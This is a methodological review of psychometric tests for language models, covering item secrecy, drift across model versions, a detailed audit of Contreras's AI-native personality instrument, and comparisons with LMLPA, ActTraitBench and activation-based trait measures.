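The R.U.Psycho package's *Define Experiments* documentation lists no dedicated field for the intended use, access dates, reliability coefficients, norms or deviations. Researchers can add these to a free-form metadata field, but the format doesn't require them to. The exported table of answers has columns for the question, model, persona, seed and answer, but none for the time of the run.

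The file should also come with scoring code. In one experiment, *R.U.Psycho?* gave models the 21 questions of the Beck Depression Inventory, a human questionnaire with answers numbered from 0 to 3. It then reversed the options, so that 3 meant no symptom, and subtracted each reversed answer from 3 before scoring. Without that subtraction, a model that reported no symptoms would score 63, the worst possible score, instead of 0.

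A second package, psychscanner, has a similar format. Its *ExpCard & ExpCardInit* describes a card that lists the model, provider, task file and personas. The card's field for model settings is empty by default, so the temperature may not appear unless the researcher enters it.

### Open items or secret ones

The appendix of *R.U.Psycho?* contains all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and all 21 questions of the depression inventory. Readers can see exactly which items the models answered, but this also puts another copy of both tests online, where it can enter training data. *R.U.Psycho?* also mentions the risk that companies might train closed models to perform as desired on selected questionnaires.

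Keeping the items secret does more harm with a caution questionnaire than with a mathematics benchmark. A few outside checkers can verify the answers to hidden mathematics problems, but a caution item has no right answer, so its wording is an important part of the evidence. Readers who can't see the items can't object that, for example, none of them mentions doses. Secrecy is also less useful for a caution questionnaire, because models can often recognise the trait an item measures even if they have never seen the item.

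One compromise is to publish half of the items and hold back the rest. Readers can then judge what kind of items the test uses, and a gap between a model's average scores on the two halves may reveal a leak. Suppose a test has 80 items, and a model's average answers vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the average scores on two sets of 40 items has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/40) = 0.18, so a leak that shifted the published half by less than about 0.35 points could go unnoticed. Comparing the gap with an older model's gap on the same items would make the check more sensitive.

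Readers still have to trust that the hidden half of the items resembles the published half. Testers can earn some of that trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the hidden items before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the code. When the testers release the items, others can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody replaced them.

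Testers can also release the program that generates items from templates, instead of the items. Outsiders can then inspect its rules and produce new items, and if the testers publish the seed afterwards, anyone can recreate the exact set. But a developer can use the same program to produce unlimited training material. Batches may also differ, so a comparison of two models should use the same batch for both.

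Publishers of tests for humans often sell them only to qualified users. The testers could similarly control access by letting approved researchers read the items under an agreement, or by running the test on a submitted model and returning only the scores. Access to the items allows a full check, provided that whoever grants it also admits critics, while scores alone reveal little about the test's content. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 readers had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the items, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

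For a self-report questionnaire, publishing half of the items and withholding the rest seems the best default, because readers need to see what questions the test contains. Secrecy matters more for the patient messages in a behavioural test, because a developer could train a model to answer those messages carefully without making it careful in general. Controlled access for independent clinicians would be better for these messages.

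### When the model changes or disappears

A published score describes only the version tested, which may differ from the model the company now offers under the same name. Lin cites research which found that GPT-4's performance on several benchmark tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions.

If a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody can repeat the test on it. Outsiders can still check the scoring and statistics if the testers saved the raw replies, but they can't try a new wording or reverse the answer scale.

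Companies don't always announce updates, so testers can give a hosted model the same small set of items every month. Suppose they use 20 items with ten runs each, and repeated answers to one item have a standard deviation of 0.6. The monthly average then has a standard error of 0.6/√200 ≈ 0.04, and the difference between two months has a standard error of about 0.06. A shift of more than about 0.12 points would probably not be due to chance. Testers should also compare the items separately, because a rise on some and a fall on others can leave the average unchanged.

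### When a new validation is due

Lin warns that a test's validation on one model version may not hold for a version released months later, and calls this aging of evidence "methodological half-life", but gives no fixed interval. A rule based on what has changed is more useful than an expiry date, because a test can go out of date in a week or stay usable for years.

| What changed | What to repeat |
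|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt or settings | The score, its reliability across wordings and the comparison with behaviour, for that respondent |
| Items, answer format or language | Expert review, reliability and structure, then the comparison with behaviour |
| Intended use | The evidence for the new use |
| Current models are missing from the reference pool | The norms |
| Signs that items have leaked | Every check that used those items |

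Every new version of a model needs a new score, but the test may not need a new validation. Suppose caution scores had predicted careful replies well across 60 models. If a new model's replies were about as careful as its score predicted, the old evidence would probably still apply. If several new models were less careful than their scores predicted, the test would need a new validation before anyone used it on that generation. The hospital's supplier can rerun its patient messages after every update, so it doesn't have to wait for this pattern to appear.

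Lin also proposes shared repositories of validated instruments, so that later teams can adapt tests to newer models and track how behaviour changes between versions. Models could be trained on the items in a public repository, so developers should set some items aside before depositing a test.

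## A worked audit of an instrument tested on 25 models

Contreras published the AI-native instrument's items, scoring rules and raw answers, so outsiders can run the checks on it, from content to behaviour. Contreras also filed an analysis plan before collecting data and lists each departure from it.

One entry on that list is a scoring error. In an earlier version of the paper, Contreras averaged items that pointed in opposite directions, and the resulting guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones. The reliability figures didn't reveal the mistake because they were calculated from correctly aligned items. Correcting the error removed a positive correlation between self-reported guardedness and human ratings and weakened the paper's most striking finding about LLM judges. All the figures below come from the corrected version.

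### From 12 tendencies to five traits

Contreras began with 12 candidate dimensions: agreeing with users, following instructions literally, confidence, refusal, verbosity, hedging, creativity, dwelling on worst cases, apologising, taking the initiative, warmth and self-disclosure. For each, Contreras wrote 20 agreement statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible replies each. Leading language models commented informally on the items, but the paper reports no relevance ratings from human experts, so the evidence on content is thin.

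The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered the 300 items and the 44 items of the human Big Five Inventory 30 times each. Of about 258,000 answers, 99.96 per cent were usable.

The plan was to set the number of factors by parallel analysis, which suggested 19. Contreras judged many of these too small to interpret, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five. The five factors account for 31.2 per cent of the variance in the 240 agreement statements. Contreras kept 100 of the statements and read them before naming the factors.

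| Trait | Items | Example | Effect of agreeing with any item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | "I treat each interaction as a single question-and-answer exchange" | Lowers the score |
| Deference | 26 | "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information" | Lowers the score |
| Guardedness | 16 | "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" | Raises the score |
| Boldness | 10 | "I take creative risks in my responses even when a conventional answer is available" | Raises the score |
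| Verbosity | 19 | "I often end my responses by offering to help with a related task" | Raises the score |

The names "guardedness" and "responsiveness" fit their items loosely. Only six of the 16 guardedness items come from the refusal dimension, and others concern being impersonal or preferring accuracy to agreeableness. The 29 responsiveness items come from seven of the 12 dimensions.

### What the instrument passes

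Cronbach's alpha across the 25 models ranges from 0.930 for boldness to 0.974 for deference. Scores from the first 15 runs correlate at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15, and the factor loadings from the two halves have a congruence of at least 0.957.

The split-half congruence mostly shows that 15 runs are enough for stable scores. Contreras treats it as evidence that the factors would generalise to other models, but both halves contain the same 25 models, and each model's scores hardly change between them, so a pattern that arose by chance in this set of models would appear in both halves.

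Refitting the analysis with each developer's models left out in turn is a better test. In each of the 17 refits, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed with their factor, and in 13 refits every factor kept a congruence of 0.90 or more. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611, and without Anthropic's three, the congruence for guardedness fell to 0.806. Removing a single model, Kimi K2.5, lowered the congruence for boldness to 0.867. The structure doesn't come from any one developer's models, though each refit still shares at least 21 models with the original analysis.

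### Scales that count agreement in one direction

Contreras warns that boldness and verbosity kept only two reverse-keyed items each. Those items were reverse-keyed for the dimensions they were written to measure, but the factor analysis regrouped the items. Under the final instrument's published scoring key, agreeing with any item in a scale moves the score in the same direction, as the table above shows. None of the five scales can therefore separate its trait from a habit of agreeing.

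A model that answered 4 to all 100 statements would score 2 on responsiveness and deference and 4 on the other three traits, so it would appear to have a distinctive personality.

Some scales count opposite statements in the same direction. A model loses responsiveness points for agreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also for agreeing with "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". It gains boldness points both for stating things plainly without qualification and for adding reminders that individual situations differ. A habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content would produce such pairs.

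The same models' answers to a human Big Five questionnaire show how much this can inflate alpha. For extraversion, alpha was 0.167 with all the items and 0.932 with only the forward-keyed ones. The other four scales also contain reverse-keyed items and still reached alphas of 0.63 to 0.80, so response bias probably isn't the only factor.

The correlations between the AI-native traits support the same mixed reading. The three largest (0.43 between responsiveness and deference, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −0.64 between deference and guardedness) all have the sign that a habit of agreeing would produce. The other seven are 0.28 or smaller in magnitude, which a single strong habit wouldn't explain.

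Contreras reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within a scale. If that comparison uses the original keys, as it appears to, it can't detect the problem.

### Fit, format and wording

The plan required a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08. The strict confirmatory model had a CFI of 0.528, and a more flexible model that lets items load on several factors had 0.646. Both met the RMSEA criterion, at 0.079 and 0.072. Contreras argues that CFI falls as the number of items per factor grows, and the flexible model reached 0.943 with only the four strongest items for each trait. That is a fair defence of a short form, but the scores Contreras compared with behaviour came from all 100 items.

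The models' rankings on the agreement items and the scenarios were unrelated (average correlation −0.067), so at most one format can be measuring the intended tendencies well. Contreras used the agreement items for the later analyses and left the scenarios for future work. The public data would let someone check whether scenario choices predict behaviour any better than the agreement items do.

Nobody has tested the instrument with paraphrased items. Every statement had one wording, and the response scale always ran from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The stability figure of 0.965 therefore accounts only for chance differences between runs. In the earlier invented example of wording error, the same design made a reliability of 0.39 look like 0.97.

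### The behavioural test

For the comparison with behaviour, Contreras used 20 everyday messages, four for each trait. One user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, another asks when the Roman Empire fell, and a third wants a realistic scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. Each model replied to each message five times, giving 2,500 replies.

Contreras measured the replies in three ways:

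- 151 people rated a subset of 300 replies on five statements, one per trait. For guardedness, the statement was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked".
- Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the 2,500 replies on the same statements, and none of them rated models from its own developer.
- Software counted words, disclaimers, offers of further help and other features of the text.

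The human raters agreed only modestly about single replies, with intraclass correlations from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness. The models had a median of 37 ratings each, and averaging these gave the reliabilities in the table. The judges agreed closely on guardedness (average correlation 0.83) but poorly on deference (0.32).

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | First column corrected for unreliability | Human and judge ratings of the same 300 replies |
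|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.38 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Self-report correlates with human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlations in the last column are somewhat inflated because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the range of the judges' scores. When the judges' scores cover all the replies, they still correlate with human ratings at 0.51 on average. The models therefore differ in ways that independent observers can detect, and a good questionnaire could have predicted some of those differences.

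With 25 models, the margin of error for a single trait's correlation with human ratings is roughly 0.35 to 0.45 either way. None of the five correlations differs significantly from zero, but any of the traits could still have a modest true correlation with human ratings.

The result for guardedness is the most damaging. Guardedness has the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between humans and judges, so noisy ratings can't explain why self-report fails to track it. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it the most guarded of the nine prominent models Contreras profiled. A hospital supplier who used the self-report scale to measure caution could easily pick the wrong model.

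The choice of messages may partly explain this result, since a question about the Roman Empire gives a model little reason to be guarded. On the four messages written to test guardedness, self-report correlated with human ratings at +0.35. That figure is based on a median of only seven ratings per model, and its confidence interval includes zero.

### Verbosity as a partial exception

The reliability of the two measures limited the verbosity correlation to a maximum of about 0.56. The observed 0.40 is 71 per cent of that maximum, which gives the corrected value of 0.71. Verbosity also had the strongest results when Contreras analysed each message separately, with an average correlation of 0.22 and a positive correlation for 13 of the 20 messages.

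However, self-reported verbosity hardly predicts response length. It correlates at 0.12 with the number of words a model writes, compared with 0.44 for human ratings of verbosity and 0.87 for the judges' ratings. Many items in the scale concern disclaimers and offers of help, so length may be the wrong criterion. The scale correlates at 0.35 with the number of offers, which is just distinguishable from zero.

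A more serious doubt is that much of the evidence for verbosity as an exception comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Its self-reported verbosity is 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people also rated it the least verbose of the 25. A rough recalculation from the published standard scores gives a correlation between self-reports and people's ratings of 0.35 for all the models and about 0.11 without this one. Contreras's developer-by-developer check gave correlations from 0.20 to 0.47. Verbosity may still be a real exception.

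### Where judges side with self-report

On responsiveness, self-report correlates at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's, even though people and judges correlate at 0.59 with each other. Suppose a single trait produced all three sets of scores, with loadings a for self-report, b for the judges and c for people. The three correlations would be

self-report and judges = ab, judges and people = bc, self-report and people = ac

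Multiplying the first two gives ab²c, which can't exceed ac because b² is at most 1. Self-report and people's ratings should therefore correlate at 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31 or more, but they correlate at 0.18. Random error in the ratings can't explain the gap, because it would only lower the loadings.

One explanation is that judges and self-reports share something that people don't respond to. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common standard of how a helpful assistant sounds. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't seem to be the shared factor, because controlling for them raised the correlation between self-reports and judges to 0.67.

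The evidence for this is only suggestive. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the observed correlation and the minimum runs from −0.36 to +0.07, which includes zero. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gives p = 0.042, which would not be significant after correction for testing five traits. The earlier version of the paper reported a formal rejection of a single common trait, with p = 0.007, but correcting the scoring error removed that result. The responsiveness scale also contains the contradictory items described above, so it is hard to say what the judges would be sharing.

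Even so, the case shows how a validation study could go wrong. A developer with no human ratings would see a correlation of 0.53 and probably call the responsiveness scale valid, and adding more judges wouldn't reveal a mistake they all shared.

### Verdicts and the next study

Contreras acknowledges most of the study's limits, including the small number of models, the relatedness of those models, the use of only 20 messages, and modest agreement between raters. The correction for unreliability accounts for noisy ratings but not for the narrow choice of messages. The small number of models matters more for the separate traits than for the overall pattern, which didn't depend on any one developer.

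The paper's main conclusion is harder to accept in full. Contreras argues that borrowed human vocabulary can't explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, because the traits come from the behaviour of models. That is right, but scales that reward agreement in one direction and mix several topics could also fail to predict behaviour, even if models described themselves accurately.

| Evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
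|---|---|---|
| Content | Thin | Experts rate the items in their final scales |
| Stability across runs | Strong | A test with new versions of the models |
| Stability across wordings | Untested | Ten wordings, with the response scale in both directions |
| Control of response bias | Fails | Scales with equal numbers of items in each direction |
| Factor structure | Provisional | The same factors appear in models released later |
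| Agreement between formats | Fails | Revised scenarios rank the models as the statements do |
| Prediction of behaviour | No support for four traits, weak support for verbosity | Correlations with human ratings in a larger set of models |

The first follow-up needs no new data. Each original dimension had 20 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, so anyone can use the public answers to rescore refusal and verbosity while removing the effect of the models' tendency to agree with statements. If those scores track the human ratings better than the factor scales do, the problem is the factor scales rather than self-report itself.

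Contreras estimates that a new study would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40 with 80 per cent power. That is feasible, because Zierahn and colleagues drew their 244 models from 49 families, and one model from each family would almost be enough. The study would also need more ratings. Raising the reliability of the human verbosity scores from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about 330 ratings per model, preferably spread over many new messages. Guardedness would need about 90 per model.

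The same study could include questions about specific behaviours, which *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found more predictive than broad traits under some conditions. The questionnaire and the messages should be in separate conversations to avoid priming. If balanced guardedness scores then correlated at 0.40 or more with human ratings, the verdict on behaviour would have to change. A correlation near zero in 50 unrelated models would rule out a true correlation above about 0.28 and greatly strengthen the case that the models' self-descriptions themselves are at fault.

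## What published instruments and reviews show in practice

Reviews of the wider field find a mix of strengths and gaps like that in Contreras's instrument. They mostly cover tests designed for humans and given to models, so they describe instruments built for AI systems only indirectly.

### Twenty-five studies from 2022 and 2023

Löhn and colleagues rated 25 studies published between June 2022 and September 2023 against their seven requirements. The studies used 34 tests of 12 constructs, such as personality, creativity and moral attitudes. Only ten of the studies tested more than one model.

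| Requirement | Studies it applies to | Not mentioned | Only discussed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 25 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Validity | 25 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Suitable format | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Non-disclosure of the test | 25 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Validity for every model | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Validity of translations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Transparent use | 25 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

The last column counts every attempt, including those that failed. One of the 12 teams that investigated reliability found that its models either changed their answers when the options were reversed or picked the same option whatever it meant. Nine teams changed the items to avoid contamination, but only one showed that the new items still worked. Of the 21 teams that tried to be transparent, only two fully succeeded. The others usually fell short because they used a proprietary model that might later become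 unavailable, which is more a problem of access than of disclosure.

Eighteen of the 25 studies did not investigate validity, and some of the evidence in the other seven was weak. For example, one team compared a model's anxiety scores with its results on cognitive tasks, but nobody had validated those tasks for models either.

Löhn and colleagues agreed on each rating together in meetings, so they have no figure for how closely independent raters would have matched. The counts also come from the field's early days, so they can't show whether practice has improved since.

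### Two later reviews

The systematic review by Ye and colleagues, revised in March 2026, covers tests of personality, values, morality, attitudes and cognitive abilities. It includes studies that only gave a model a scale and reported the score. Its chapter on validation describes patterns in the evidence but doesn't count how many studies report each kind of evidence.

Studies can report high alphas alongside low agreement between versions of a test partly because researchers often calculate the two figures on different respondents. For alpha, many treat one model under many prompts as a population, while researchers who compare versions usually treat the model as one individual. If the prompts describe very different characters, answers to the items vary together from character to character, which raises alpha. Both figures can be correct for the same model, since it may play characters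 coherently while its own score depends on how the items are worded.

Reliability also varies by subject and type of model. Ye and colleagues find models generally more reliable on personality tests than on political opinion surveys. In one survey study they cite, the answers looked uniformly random after correcting for models' preference for the option labelled "A". Instruction-trained models were more reliable than base models in personality tests with assigned roles, but base models answered questions about values more consistently.

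There is less evidence on validity. Researchers rarely check whether newly written or generated items cover the construct. When they compare the values models show on forced-choice tests with those they show in conversations with users, the two often differ, and Ye and colleagues report similar differences for personality and morality.

*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reviews research from January 2020 to December 2025. The MBTI, or Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions. The reviewers kept 26 studies from more than 200 records. These include studies in which models guess people's personalities from text, so 26 is not a count of tests taken by models. The reviewers also excluded studies without evaluation metrics, so their sample is probably better documented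 than the field as a whole.

Tshimula and colleagues conclude that models show reproducible profiles that depend on context and often lean towards socially desirable traits. The MBTI is a poor basis for such profiles because it is unreliable even in people. In research they cite, only 47 per cent of people got the same type when they retook the test after five weeks.

### Human traits, new questions

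In *LMLPA*, the rival team of Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) credits the developers of the Machine Personality Inventory with pioneering adapted tests but criticises them for describing the adaptation too briefly and leaving out essential tests of reliability and validity. TRAIT, another personality test made for models, also measures human traits. Its developers checked whether answers stayed the same when they rephrased prompts and reordered options, and Ye and colleagues report that it achieved higher validity and reliability than other personality measures. Those measures perform so poorly that TRAIT could still be inadequate.

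Zheng and colleagues published more detailed evidence for their own adapted instrument, the Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment (LMLPA). They turned the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory into open questions about language. For example, an item about being depressed became a question about the extent to which the model generates text expressing sadness or low energy. The model replies in one sentence containing a word such as "often" or "never" and gives a reason. GPT-4 Turbo then rates the reply from 1 to 5.

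Zheng and colleagues had five people with experience in psychology review the questions in individual interviews. Three reviewers rated their own knowledge of the Big Five at 5 out of 5, and the other two rated theirs at 3 and 2. Their comments improved the questions. For example, a question about adapting to contradictory instructions, meant to measure a forgiving nature, was replaced with one about staying kind to a rude user. However, Zheng and colleagues don't report relevance ratings, so readers can't calculate a content validity index.

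Their main argument for open questions is that reversing the options changes scores less. They measured this with GPT-4 Turbo and Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What they reversed | Answers or ratings that changed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The answer scale of the original inventory | 16 of 44 | 0.401 |
| The list of frequency words in LMLPA's instructions | 7 of 44 | 0.730 |
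| The rating scale GPT-4 Turbo used to score the replies | 6 of 44 | 0.877 |

Zheng and colleagues compare 0.401 for the original scale with 0.877 for LMLPA, which uses open questions. But 0.877 measures the rater's consistency, and the figure for the model taking the test is 0.730. Comparing 0.401 with 0.730 still unfairly favours LMLPA, because reversing the original scale changed which number meant agreement, while reversing LMLPA's frequency words changed only their order. The 95 per cent intervals for these two figures also overlap slightly (0.175 to 0.626 and 0.554 to 0.905). Open questions probably improve consistency, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

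Zheng and colleagues needed many respondents for the other statistics, so they had GPT-4 Turbo play 250 characters. They made the characters by combining each of ten short biographies with each of 25 personality descriptions, such as "Very warm, Very kind, Very cooperative". Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.869 to 0.936. The descriptions named the traits being measured, so GPT-4 Turbo could have produced high alphas just by following instructions.

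A principal component analysis of LMLPA, a method related to factor analysis, gave four components instead of the expected five. The conscientiousness items were spread over several components, mainly those dominated by openness and neuroticism. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to different traits appearing in similar language. That is plausible, but it also means that LMLPA's conscientiousness score is hard to separate from its other scores.

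Campbell and Fiske's criteria for convergent and discriminant validity call for a second method of measuring the same traits. Zheng and colleagues misread this requirement when they called both forms of validity "not applicable" because, to their knowledge, no earlier questionnaire had targeted language models. They had already given GPT-4 Turbo the original inventory and could have given it to all 250 characters too.

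In a final test, Zheng and colleagues prompted three models to adopt each trait at five levels. Scores generally rose with the instructed level but did not reach the undesirable extremes. However, Llama 3 8B's neuroticism score fell to about 2 when the instructed level was 5. Zheng and colleagues suspect safety training is the cause, but the test may also have failed to detect a real change. LMLPA is still a self-report measure, because GPT-4 Turbo rates the model's claims about its own text.

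### Decisions instead of self-descriptions

*ActTraitBench* compares a model's self-descriptions with its small decisions. It is an adapted instrument because it uses traits from the BFI-2, a human Big Five questionnaire. In each of 11 tasks, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as the points it would allocate to someone or the extra price it would pay. It then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 5, and software converts the rating to the human score at the same percentile.

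The developers first tried the tasks on people in China and replaced any task whose ratings didn't correlate significantly with the same people's BFI-2 answers. After three rounds, the remaining tasks had correlations of 0.21 to 0.54, in samples of 47 or 94 people. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because this procedure also keeps a few tasks that correlated by chance. The developers acknowledge the problem and recommend testing a new sample.

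With the tasks combined into five traits, behaviour correlated with self-report on the same trait at 0.38 to 0.56, and most correlations between different traits were low or not significant. This is decent convergent and discriminant evidence, but it comes entirely from human participants. Applying it to models requires assuming that the same decisions reveal the same traits in them.

GPT-5.4's scores agreed closely with those of four human raters. On 200 answers from people and models, its score matched their median exactly in 64 per cent of cases and was within one point of it in 98.5 per cent.

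The developers then tested 14 models three times each and calculated a gap for every run:

gap = ⅕ × Σ (self-report − behaviour)²

where the sum covers the Big Five. The average gap was 0.445 for people, and 11 of the 14 models exceeded it, with MiniMax M2.5 highest at 2.170. All but one of the models described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested. GLM-5 gave itself a neuroticism score of 1.08, but its decisions scored 3.39.

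Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap between the two measures, 0.189, largely because most of its scores on both were close to 3. A small gap therefore isn't necessarily evidence of accurate self-knowledge.

The gap also doesn't show whether self-reports rank the models correctly, but the published averages allow a rough check. Across the 14 models, self-report and behaviour correlate at −0.17 for extraversion, −0.10 for agreeableness, 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism and 0.07 for openness, with a mean of −0.03. None of the five correlations is significant, because with 14 models a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be so. The true correlation for a single trait could still be as large as the human ones, but these results don't support choosing a model by its self-report.

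The gap also appears to be unstable. In a second experiment, 13 of the models had to state their personality, relate it to the situation and plan a consistent choice before deciding, which reduced their average gap from 1.130 to 0.892. But the same models had averaged about 0.82 in the main experiment, without any such instruction. The two baselines differ by more than the intervention reduced the gap. The second experiment's baseline came from a single run, and other parts of the set-up may have differed.

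### Reading a trait from a model's activations

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (January 2026) replaces the questionnaire with a measurement inside the network, so the model does not need an answer scale. The method still belongs with the adapted instruments because it keeps the human Big Five.

1. The tester prompts the model to express a trait and then to avoid it. An LLM judge rates both sets of replies from 0 to 100.
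2. The tester averages the model's internal activations under each prompt. The line from the "avoid" average to the "express" average gives a direction for the trait.
3. The tester averages the activations under a neutral prompt and calculates how far along that line they fall.
4. That position, limited to the range from 0 to 1, sets the score between the two judged ratings.

In symbols,

score = low + c × (high − low), with c = (n · p) / (p · p)

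where p is the step from "avoid" to "express", n is the step from "avoid" to neutral, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If p is (4, 2) and n is (1, 2), then c = (4 + 4)/(16 + 4) = 0.4. With judged ratings of 20 and 90, the model scores 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48.

The developers report that their scores are much more stable under rewording and role-play than questionnaire scores are. They average over many inputs and several replies to each, so a fair comparison would average the questionnaire scores just as heavily. Stability also doesn't show that the line represents the trait. If a model told to be agreeable also writes longer replies, the line partly represents length, and a wordy model would score higher for agreeableness.

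The method needs access to a model's internals, which rules out most hosted models unless their developers cooperate.

### Constructs taken from models

A team that overlaps with Ye and colleagues looked for constructs in models themselves before Contreras did, building an AI-native value system in 2025. The team created hundreds of simulated participants by prompting models with different values. It measured values from free text by breaking the text into items, scoring each one and combining the scores. In their review, Ye and colleagues report the developers' own conclusion that the resulting factors are valid and outperform Schwartz's theory, a standard account of human values. They also report the developers' conclusion that value scores from free text accurately predict models' safety scores.

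Another team had derived a different value structure from models a year earlier. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that constructs derived from models may depend on the tools, tasks and models used to find them. Other researchers may therefore not find the same constructs.

Contreras's claim to have built the first instrument of this kind is too broad if it covers every AI-native measure, because the value systems came earlier. It may be right if it covers only self-report questionnaires about personality-like traits. LMLPA doesn't contradict this narrower claim, because Zheng and colleagues rewrote the items but kept the Big Five.

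### The evidence side by side

In the table, "failed" means that a test result fell short of what the developers predicted or the instrument needed, "not reported" means that the developers describe no such test, and a dash means not checked.

| Instrument | Content | Runs | Prompt variants | Structure | Convergent and discriminant | Behaviour | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Personality Inventory (adapted) | Adaptation described only briefly | – | – | – | – | – | – |
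| TRAIT (adapted) | – | – | Tested, reportedly better than other tests | – | – | – | – |
| LMLPA (adapted) | Five expert interviews | Not reported; temperature 0 | Reversed options, kappa 0.730; no rewording reported | Failed: four components, not five | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ActTraitBench (adapted) | Tasks filtered on people | Three per model | Not reported | Not reported for models | Supported in people only | Gap larger than people's in 11 of 14 models | Up to 94 people; none for models |
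| Activation-based measure (adapted) | – | Several replies, averaged | Reportedly steadier than questionnaires | – | – | – | – |
| Value system (AI-native) | Values derived from models | – | – | Reportedly better than Schwartz's theory | – | Reportedly predicts safety scores | – |
| Contreras's instrument (AI-native) | No expert ratings | 30 per item, r at least 0.965 | Not reported | Failed: CFI 0.528 | Failed: formats unrelated | Failed: average r 0.09 | 25 models, no defined population |

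Developers most often meet the standards they can check with the test's own answers. They choose a format that models can handle, publish their settings, and report alpha or agreement between runs. They most often fail to provide discriminant evidence, evidence of validity for each model, and norms for a defined population of models. Some researchers thoroughly test how rewording affects the answers, while others don't test it at all.

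### Why the same checks go missing

The price of running models doesn't explain the gaps. To calculate alpha, Zheng and colleagues collected 11,000 replies (250 × 44) and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each one. With another 11,000 short answers to the original inventory, they could also have calculated convergent and discriminant correlations. Contreras could have spread the 30 conversations per item over several wordings.

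Jung and colleagues used several item and prompt variations, even though new wordings take time to write. Cost is a better explanation for missing human judgements, especially if the judges have to be clinicians, but ordinary participants can be cheap. Participants in the *ActTraitBench* study received about 20 yuan each, or less than 2,000 yuan for a sample of 94.

In 2023, a shortage of models was a good excuse for skipping checks that need many models, as 15 of the 25 studies reviewed by Löhn and colleagues covered only one. The excuse is weaker now that Zhao and colleagues have analysed 80 models and Zierahn and colleagues 244. It also doesn't explain why a developer would skip the rewording check, which needs only one model.

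The evidence that these instruments predict behaviour is weak largely because there is no agreed criterion to test them against. Zheng and colleagues treat the personality a model is told to adopt as the correct answer, so a model scores well by following instructions. *ActTraitBench* uses tasks chosen for how well they matched people's self-reports. Contreras used human ratings of everyday conversations, and the value system was checked against safety scores. Because each instrument was tested against a different criterion, these results don't show which one predicts behaviour best.

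A shared set of human-rated conversations, collected from the same models that took every instrument, would make the results comparable. Developers can choose a criterion before such a set exists, because stating what a score is for already narrows the options.
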